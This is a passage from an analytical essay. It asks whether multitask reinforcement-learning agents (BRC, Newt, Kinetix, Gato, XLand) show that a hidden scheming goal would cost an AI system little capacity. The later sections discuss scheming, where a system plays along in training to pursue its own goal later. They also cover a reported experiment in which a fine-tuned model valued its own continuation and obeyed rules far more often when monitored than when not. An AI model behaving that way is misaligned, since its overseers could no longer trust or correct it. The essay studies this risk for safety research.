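The BRC team also ran an experiment that earlier work on these agents lacks. They trained agents on 3, 6 or 9 of the humanoid tasks and scored them all on the same three, which every agent had practised. Each task got a million steps, so agents with more tasks had just as much data for each. Scores on the three shared tasks rose as the team added others, most clearly in the largest networks. Each extra task therefore had a negative cost, using the earlier definition of cost as points lost. However, nine tasks for the same body is a small range, and learning to balance and walk probably helps with all of them.

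On a harder set of 20 humanoid tasks, the generalist reached the final performance of the best single-task agents with half as much play per task and a fortieth as many weight updates. Each of its updates covers all 20 tasks, while the specialists need separate updates for each task, which accounts for a factor of 20. The halved play accounts for the other factor of 2.

The team also trained BRC networks of 16 million, 64 million, 256 million and 1 billion parameters on the 80 tasks from *TD-MPC2*. The largest matched the older agent's final score after 64,000 steps per task, about a hundredth of the six million in the recordings. Larger networks needed less play to reach a given score, and this gain continued up to a billion parameters, the largest size tested. Since a larger network can make up for less experience in this range, a score that improves with size doesn't show that the smaller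 network had run out of capacity, because it may only have needed more training.

When BRC learned from the recordings instead of by playing, it scored slightly below *TD-MPC2* and nearly 20% below the BRC agent that played for itself. Both BRC agents had the same network and tasks, so the gap between them came from the data and the way the agent learned from it.

BRC's results also contrast with those of Tang and colleagues' assembly policy. One BRC agent learned to manipulate 85 objects of different shapes with a simulated hand. The team then froze all its weights and gave it 29 new objects. For each new object, they tried the embeddings of the 85 old ones, using about 300 steps of play, and kept the one that worked best. The agent succeeded more than 90% of the time. It had learned more shapes than the assembly policy had, and it handled the new ones without any change to its weights.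 But turning an object in a hand tolerates far more error than fitting a plug into a socket with a millimetre to spare, and BRC's agent had the same goal for every object.

### Two hundred tasks

*Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) has the largest set of separately defined tasks in this group. Hansen, Su and Wang built a benchmark of 200 tasks from ten sources, including walking robots, robot arms, arcade games and Atari. They trained a single agent, Newt, which extends *TD-MPC2*, on all of them by trial and error.

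Much of Newt's design addresses the causes of interference listed above. The critic predicts the logarithm of the value, sorted into bins. Values of 10 and 1,000 differ by a factor of 100, but their natural logarithms, 2.3 and 6.9, differ by a factor of 3. Each task also has its own discount, because short and long tasks require looking ahead by different amounts.

Every task comes with a written instruction that describes the robot and what it should do. Some tasks need one because they share the same table and objects, so the agent can't tell from the scene which object to move. Hansen and colleagues chose sentences over task numbers because a number has no meaning for a task the agent hasn't trained on.

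Newt first trains on 10 to 40 demonstrations per task, which the team provides to help it find rewards. During trial and error, half of the steps it learns from still come from the demonstrations, and it gets a bonus for choosing actions similar to those demonstrated.

Newt did better on average than a set of strong alternative methods, used less data and adapted quickly to new tasks. These results show that one agent can learn 200 varied tasks by trial and error. They don't measure how much Newt lost on each task by sharing its weights, because the other methods were also generalists. The team trained a specialist for each of the 200 tasks to record the demonstrations and has released all the specialists, so comparing Newt with them would measure that loss.

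Researchers were still pursuing several remedies in 2026. Judging by their titles, *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) divides the predictive model into modules, and *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes scaling to better representations.

### When the specialist is the one that fails

A gap between a generalist and its specialists can also be misleading if the specialists trained badly. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest example. The Kinetix environment generates two-dimensional physics puzzles from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The agent controls every motor and thruster and must make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. The team trained a general agent on tens of millions of random puzzles and tested it on 74 designed by people.

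The Kinetix experiments test whether a network can learn a wide variety of tasks, but they don't show how adding goals affects it, because every puzzle has the same goal. After five billion steps, the agent solved most of the small hand-designed puzzles without having practised them, and fewer of the medium ones. Its progress on the large puzzles was slow and uneven.

The team suspects that this was partly a data problem. As the random puzzles get more complex, more of them seem to be impossible, and the agent learns nothing from those. The program therefore chooses puzzles with a high value of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on the puzzle. The value is 0 for puzzles the agent always or never solves and highest, at 0.25, for puzzles it solves half the time. This excludes impossible puzzles, but useful ones become harder to find as they get rarer.

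The team also trained a specialist agent from scratch on each large hand-designed puzzle and compared it with a fine-tuned copy of the general agent. The fine-tuned copy usually did much better. On two puzzles with walking and hopping robots, it succeeded reliably, while the specialist could not and the general agent had failed before fine-tuning. On one puzzle, where a large thruster-driven shape has to get past obstacles, the fine-tuned copy learned more slowly than the specialist.

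In a puzzle called Car-Ramp, a car must jump a gap to reach a target. During training, the agent gets a small reward for each bit of progress towards the target and a small penalty for moving away. But the car needs a run-up, so it has to start by driving backwards, which is penalised. A specialist trained for a billion steps never reached the target. The general agent, which had never seen the puzzle, solved it about 5% of the time, and did so reliably after a little fine-tuning.

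The specialist's network was large enough, since a network of the same design solved the puzzle after different training. Random puzzles had presumably taught the general agent to try a run-up, which the specialist had no reason to discover. Matthews and colleagues stress that this is unusual. The fine-tuned general agent solved a puzzle that direct training could not in only 2 of 74 cases, Car-Ramp and the one with the walking robot. The general agent also trained for five billion steps, compared with the specialist's one billion. Spread over the 74 puzzles, five billion steps is about 68 million each, so covering all of them took fewer steps with general training than with a specialist for each puzzle.

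### Which causes matter at which sizes

Tang and colleagues' results suggest that faulty training lowered the scores of networks of under a million parameters, and that a lack of capacity may have contributed. Better training raised the same network's score on the same 20 assemblies from 29% to 80%, so training was at fault in the weaker versions. The only evidence for a lack of capacity at 40 or more assemblies is that the network is tiny and the total number of successes never rose much above 16.

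Among networks with a few million parameters, extra size clearly helps. But McLean and colleagues found that it helps mostly in the critic, and that an actor with a small fraction of the weights did as well. At least for ten tasks with one robot arm, the network was limited by how well it could learn the tasks, not by how many it could store.

In the BRC experiments, adding tasks raised scores on the old ones in networks of 16 million parameters or more, once the rewards were on a common scale and the network could tell its tasks apart. In Shaham and colleagues' translation models, interference similarly disappeared somewhere between 44 and 176 million parameters. But the BRC result for separate heads suggests that this size depends on the design as well as on the tasks.

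McLean and colleagues improved performance just by widening a plain network, but in the BRC experiments plain networks got worse as they grew. The tasks may explain the difference. McLean and colleagues used Meta-World, whose tasks are short, give frequent rewards for progress and all use one robot arm. The BRC comparison used a humanoid robot, which has many more joints to control. A critic that has to learn harder values may need the extra regularisation to stay stable as it grows.

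Gato is the main evidence against the idea that interference between tasks disappears once a network reaches some fixed size. It has over a billion parameters but still scored well below an Atari specialist of the same size. Gato's tasks include conversation, photographs and games that look nothing alike, while the 80 robot tasks in BRC have far more in common. The BRC results therefore don't settle whether Gato lacked capacity or trained too little on each game.

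## Do these agents show that a hidden goal would be cheap?

An AI system schemes if it behaves well in training in order to serve a goal of its own later. Suppose a trained system aims to collect as many gold coins as possible over the long term. If it went after the coins openly, its developers would retrain it, so it does what they ask until they can no longer correct it. In training, it looks the same as a system that shares its developers' goals.

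In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith defines schemers as systems that perform well in training in order to gain power. He estimates a chance of about 25% that ordinary training would produce a schemer, if the system is somewhat more capable than a person, pursues goals coherently and understands that it is in training. His estimate is not higher partly because scheming would require extra reasoning.

### What would scheming cost?

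One argument against expecting a hidden goal is that it would take up network capacity. A schemer needs its own goal, an understanding of what its developers want, and a reason to do what they want for the sake of its own goal. A system whose goal is to do what its developers want seems to need less. If parameters are scarce, training should favour the system that uses them all for its tasks.

People who worry about scheming mostly reject this version. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, heard it from his audience during the talk published as *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). He replied that a deceptive system has to compute more but isn't more complex. Any capable system has to know a lot about the world, including what its developers want. A schemer can work out what they want each time it acts, so the result is stored only in the network's temporary activations and takes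 up no weights. Hubinger thinks the schemer's weights may even be simpler, because almost any long-term goal will make it play along. An honest system needs exactly the right goal, which could be complicated to specify.

Carlsmith agrees that schemers can have simpler goals but thinks the saving is tiny. Suppose a network has 2^50 concepts, about a million billion, and each could serve as its goal. Fifty bits are enough to specify any one of them. If each bit takes one parameter, a simpler goal could save at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a network with a trillion.

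The other version concerns time, and Hubinger accepts that schemers do worse on it. Carlsmith lists three kinds of extra reasoning. A schemer has to work out that playing along serves its goal, check whether the moment to stop has come, and avoid getting caught if it also sabotages its developers' work in the meantime. He supposes that the first kind alone takes ten steps out of fewer than 10,000, or at least 0.1% of the computation. Even on a generous estimate, he thinks a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters, a share a thousand times smaller. The comparison assumes that saving a share of computation matters about as much in training as saving the same share of parameters, which nobody has established. Carlsmith calls the calculation hazy.

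### From very many goals to one more

The generalist agents seem to bear on this debate because they carry so many goals. The inference goes as follows:

1. One network of modest size can pursue a very large number of goals.
2. Adding a goal to such a network often costs few points, and sometimes raises its scores on the others.
3. Goals are cheap because they share skills and knowledge.
4. A capable system's hidden goal would also use skills and knowledge that the system needs anyway.
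5. A hidden goal would therefore take up few parameters, and a shortage of parameters gives training little reason to remove it.

The experiments support the first three steps, although Gato's Atari scores show that the second doesn't always hold. The fourth step is an analogy, and it is more plausible for some goals than others. A household robot that secretly aimed to collect coins could use the same vision and grip it uses to tidy a room. Earlier training might not help with a goal that needed unfamiliar skills, just as it didn't help Gato with *Boxing*. But the system wouldn't have to be good at its hidden goal during training, because it wouldn't be acting on it then.

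If the inference holds, it refutes the capacity argument, which Hubinger and Carlsmith already doubted. Experimental support for their doubts would still be useful, but a hidden goal differs from the goals in these experiments in four ways, and each affects how much support the experiments give.

### Nobody states a hidden goal

The XLand agent receives its goal as an input, so its weights only need to encode how to read a goal and pursue it. A hidden goal has to be stored in the weights or derived from something stored there. The XLand results don't measure how much of the network's capacity this storage would take, so they are weaker evidence that a hidden goal would need little capacity.

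A hidden goal could take up very few of a network's parameters. Picking one goal out of XLand's 10^18 takes about 60 bits, since 2^60 is roughly 1.15 × 10^18. At Carlsmith's rate of one parameter per bit, storing that choice would take about 60 of the XLand agent's three or four million parameters, or about 0.002%. This assumes that training can store a goal that compactly, which the XLand experiments didn't test. Carlsmith also doubts that we should rely on the picture of a goal as a pointer to a stored concept.

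Gato and JAT give more direct evidence, because neither has a goal input. JAT doesn't even get a prompt, so its weights must hold whatever determines how it acts once it recognises the screen. One network can therefore store many goals, although both agents' low Atari scores may be partly due to how much each has to store.

### A schemer has two goals at once

The agents usually pursue one goal at a time, while a schemer has to carry out its assigned task and keep track of its own goal. The agents' results don't show what a network needs to weigh one goal against another, which also weakens the inference.

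The XLand agent does something similar without extra weights when it switches between the options of a single goal. But it only has to compare expected rewards. A schemer would also have to estimate whether its developers could still stop it, and whether an apparent opportunity was a trap.

How much computation scheming takes depends on what the schemer does. Carlsmith compares a schemer to a spy on the Manhattan Project, who can pretend to be loyal much more easily than he can sabotage the work. A schemer that only waits can behave like any other system that seeks reward until a very obvious opportunity comes along. It might also save time by storing the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it again for every input.

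Carlsmith points out that once the stored conclusion produces the good behaviour by itself, training could fix it in place and remove the goal that led to it. The system would then no longer be a schemer, so the form of scheming that needs the least computation may also be the least stable.

### Training never rewarded the hidden goal

The generalist agents learned every goal from reward or demonstrations. A hidden goal has neither, and networks often lose what training doesn't maintain, as SIMA 2 lost some of its reasoning ability when it learned to play games. This could make a hidden goal harder to keep, even if it uses almost none of the network's capacity.

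Hubinger expects the opposite. A schemer behaves equally well in training whether it wants coins or stamps, so the reward creates no pressure to change which one it wants. Only regularisation, which discourages extreme weights, would still act on the goal. Carlsmith mentions an objection he first heard from the researcher Katja Grace, that if the reward doesn't depend on the goal's content, nothing keeps the goal fixed and it may drift. Drift would be a problem for a schemer trying to protect a particular goal, but it would reassure developers much less, since the system could drift from one hidden goal to the next.

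AdA's apparent preference for black cubes, or for going left, shows that training can leave an unwanted tendency in place even when that tendency lowers the agent's score. But AdA wasn't concealing anything, and a preference for one side is far simpler than a plan to deceive.

Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, tested the question more directly. They fine-tuned Kimi K2.6, an openly available language model, on 11,298 synthetic documents and 718 practice episodes. The model then aimed to help as many people as possible over time, and it valued its own continued operation as a means to that. It treated rules as means to an end and knew how oversight works. None of the documents or episodes showed it behaving differently when someone was watching.

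The team then trained the model by reinforcement learning in three settings where a company rule conflicted with helping the user. In one, the model was a sales agent that had to recommend a paid plan to customers who needed only the free one. The reward depended on the quality of the work and obedience to the rule. Every training episode was monitored, so a model that obeyed only when watched would have earned the same reward as one that always obeyed.

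The team measured how much more often the model obeyed the rule when it was monitored than when it was not. Before reinforcement learning, the gap was 1 to 18 percentage points, depending on the setting. Afterwards it was 43 to 95 points. When the model obeyed under monitoring, it nearly always treated obedience in its written reasoning as a way to deal with oversight.

This is evidence that a goal can survive training that never rewards it directly, because the goal can produce behaviour that training does reward. It also supports the claim that such a goal takes up little of a network. The team made all its changes with rank-8 LoRA corrections. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, each correction has 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the matrix. The team reports no significant loss of capability at any stage.

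However, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues deliberately implanted the goal. They also chose the wording of each setting partly to get the largest share of scheming in the model's reasoning. A control model without the implanted traits, given the same reinforcement learning, showed no such behaviour in two of the three settings and some in the third, which the team attributes to rule-following. The effect appeared fully in one other model and partly in another, but not in the Nemotron models. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can strengthen a disposition to scheme, but not that ordinary training would create one. It ran for only 20 steps, so it doesn't show whether the disposition would survive a long training run.

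### Scores don't measure time spent reasoning

A generalist does the same amount of arithmetic for each action however many goals it has learned. Its scores are therefore no evidence about a system that has to use some of its computation to work out why it should comply with training. This difference matters most, because it means the generalists don't weaken the argument that a hidden goal takes extra computation time. At best, they show that a hidden goal takes little space to store.

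Another reply to the time argument doesn't depend on generalist agents. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, and 50 of them are about why it should play along with training, the extra reasoning takes up 0.5% of the total. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) uses DeepSeek-R1-Zero as its example and guesses that such small inefficiencies don't matter for reasoning models, because training doesn't press hard enough to remove them.

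The share would be larger on easy questions, since the same 50 tokens are equal to a quarter of the total if a question needs only 200. Hubinger suggests that pressure to keep reasoning short on every input might therefore produce a system that doesn't scheme on simple inputs but still might on inputs that need long reasoning anyway.

Developers could also deliberately make a hidden goal harder for a system to keep. Carlsmith suggests putting systems under more time pressure, making them plan in text that people can read, and setting better traps. Hubinger thinks that a strong preference for fast computation would make systems worse at their jobs. He cites an experiment with translation models in which the smallest models that could fit the training data did worst on new data, and larger ones did better. But a developer could use modest time pressure without choosing the smallest possible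 network. Carlsmith thinks a modest preference for speed might be enough if the disadvantage of the extra time a hidden goal takes is much larger than the advantage of its simplicity.

The essay on reasoning models concludes that scheming is less likely than its writer once thought, but for a reason unrelated to the resources a hidden goal would use. These models first learned from human text, in which someone who secretly plots against others is rarely also working hard at mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning adds comparatively little information, so the reasoning stays close to the human pattern. The essay lowers its estimate of the probability of scheming in the first systems that could speed up safety research tenfold from about 25% to about 15%. A commenter objected that one experimental OpenAI model reasoned at great length about what would earn reward, and did so more as its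 training went on. This is evidence that training doesn't always remove long reasoning about the training process, but that reasoning may have helped the model earn enough reward to make up for the extra computation.

### How small a loss could a test detect?

Even without these four differences, the experiments couldn't show that a goal costs nothing. If an agent succeeds with probability p, the standard error of its measured success rate over n test episodes is

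√(p(1 − p) / n)

A success rate of 50% measured over 200 trials has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Gato scored 75% on BossLevel over 50 episodes, which gives a standard error of about 6 points, so we can't tell whether it was really worse than the specialist that scored 77%.

Comparing two agents is harder because both measurements have errors. With n episodes each and success rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5 / n). The table shows how many episodes each agent needs before the difference is twice its standard error, a common threshold for statistical significance. The last column gives the robot testing time per agent, at 20 seconds per episode.

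| Difference to detect | Episodes per agent | Robot time per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 200 | About 1 hour |
| 5 points | 800 | About 4 hours |
| 1 point | 20,000 | Nearly 5 days |
| 0.1 points | 2 million | About 15 months |

Testing on more episodes doesn't remove the differences between training runs. If two networks with the same design and data typically end up a couple of points apart by chance, a 1-point gap between one generalist and one specialist is weak evidence of a real difference. If the final scores of such runs had a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a 1-point drop in score at the same threshold would take 32 training runs of each kind of agent, even with unlimited testing. SIMA's specialists each had one training run.

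The estimated performance loss from scheming may be far smaller than one point out of 100. If losing 0.1% of its computation hurts a system as much as having 0.1% fewer parameters, a score of 60 would fall by about 0.012 points under the AdA scaling formula with the illustrative exponent of 0.3. Detecting that drop would take more than 130 million episodes per agent, so the generalist experiments can't rule out a loss of the size Carlsmith has in mind.

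### Could training act on a cost that tests can't detect?

Training can reduce the harm a hidden goal does to performance without comparing finished agents to measure it. Each of its many updates changes every weight slightly in the direction that improves the result on recent data. Training also responds to changes too small to affect the success rate. If a network raises its probability of a recorded action from 0.900 to 0.901, the loss falls by about 0.0011 even if the agent succeeds as often as before.

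Small pressures also add up. If each update pushes a weight in a consistent direction, but with random noise 100 times as large as the push, the total push grows in proportion to the number of updates, while the total noise typically grows only with its square root. After a million updates, the number used to train Gato, the total push is ten times as large as the noise. After 10,000 updates, roughly the number in DeepSeek R1's reinforcement learning, the two are equal. After 20 updates, the number in Mitrani Hadida and colleagues' experiment, the push is still much smaller than the noise.

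The example favours the view that a hidden goal's extra reasoning matters, because it assumes that training can remove that reasoning in small steps that each raise the reward. If a system's good behaviour depends on its hidden goal, weakening the goal a little may make the behaviour worse, and training would then strengthen the goal. The extra reasoning can persist for years of training if every small change away from it lowers the reward.

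Someone could argue that the extra resources a hidden goal uses would decide whether training produces a schemer or an honest system. The two behave identically in training, and when they earn the same reward, even a tiny difference in resources could determine which one training favours. If the schemer's extra reasoning leaves it less computation for the task, it would also earn slightly less reward. This argument is strongest for long training runs with tight limits on computation.

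The opposing argument is that other pressures are much larger. Carlsmith himself says that the size of a system's scratchpad, or how early training stops, could easily matter more than a 0.1% saving. Results from the generalist agents give this view some support. Better training alone raised Tang and colleagues' assembly policy from 29% to 80%, and training that misses 50 points of performance may well also fail to remove a 0.1% inefficiency. But the weaker training may have missed those points because it never found the right movements, which is a different problem from trimming reasoning that a system already does. In Mitrani Hadida and colleagues' experiment, the models' starting dispositions clearly mattered, since the same reinforcement learning had very different effects on the model with the implanted traits and on the control.

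*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* proposes an experiment to test the time argument. A researcher would start with a model that opens its reasoning with a short passage of scheming, then give it about as much reinforcement learning as DeepSeek-R1-Zero had, with a mild penalty for length. The essay gives a 75% chance that the scheming would survive, partly because reinforcement learning can only favour behaviour that the model sometimes tries. If almost every answer opens with the passage, training can rarely compare it with an answer that leaves it out.
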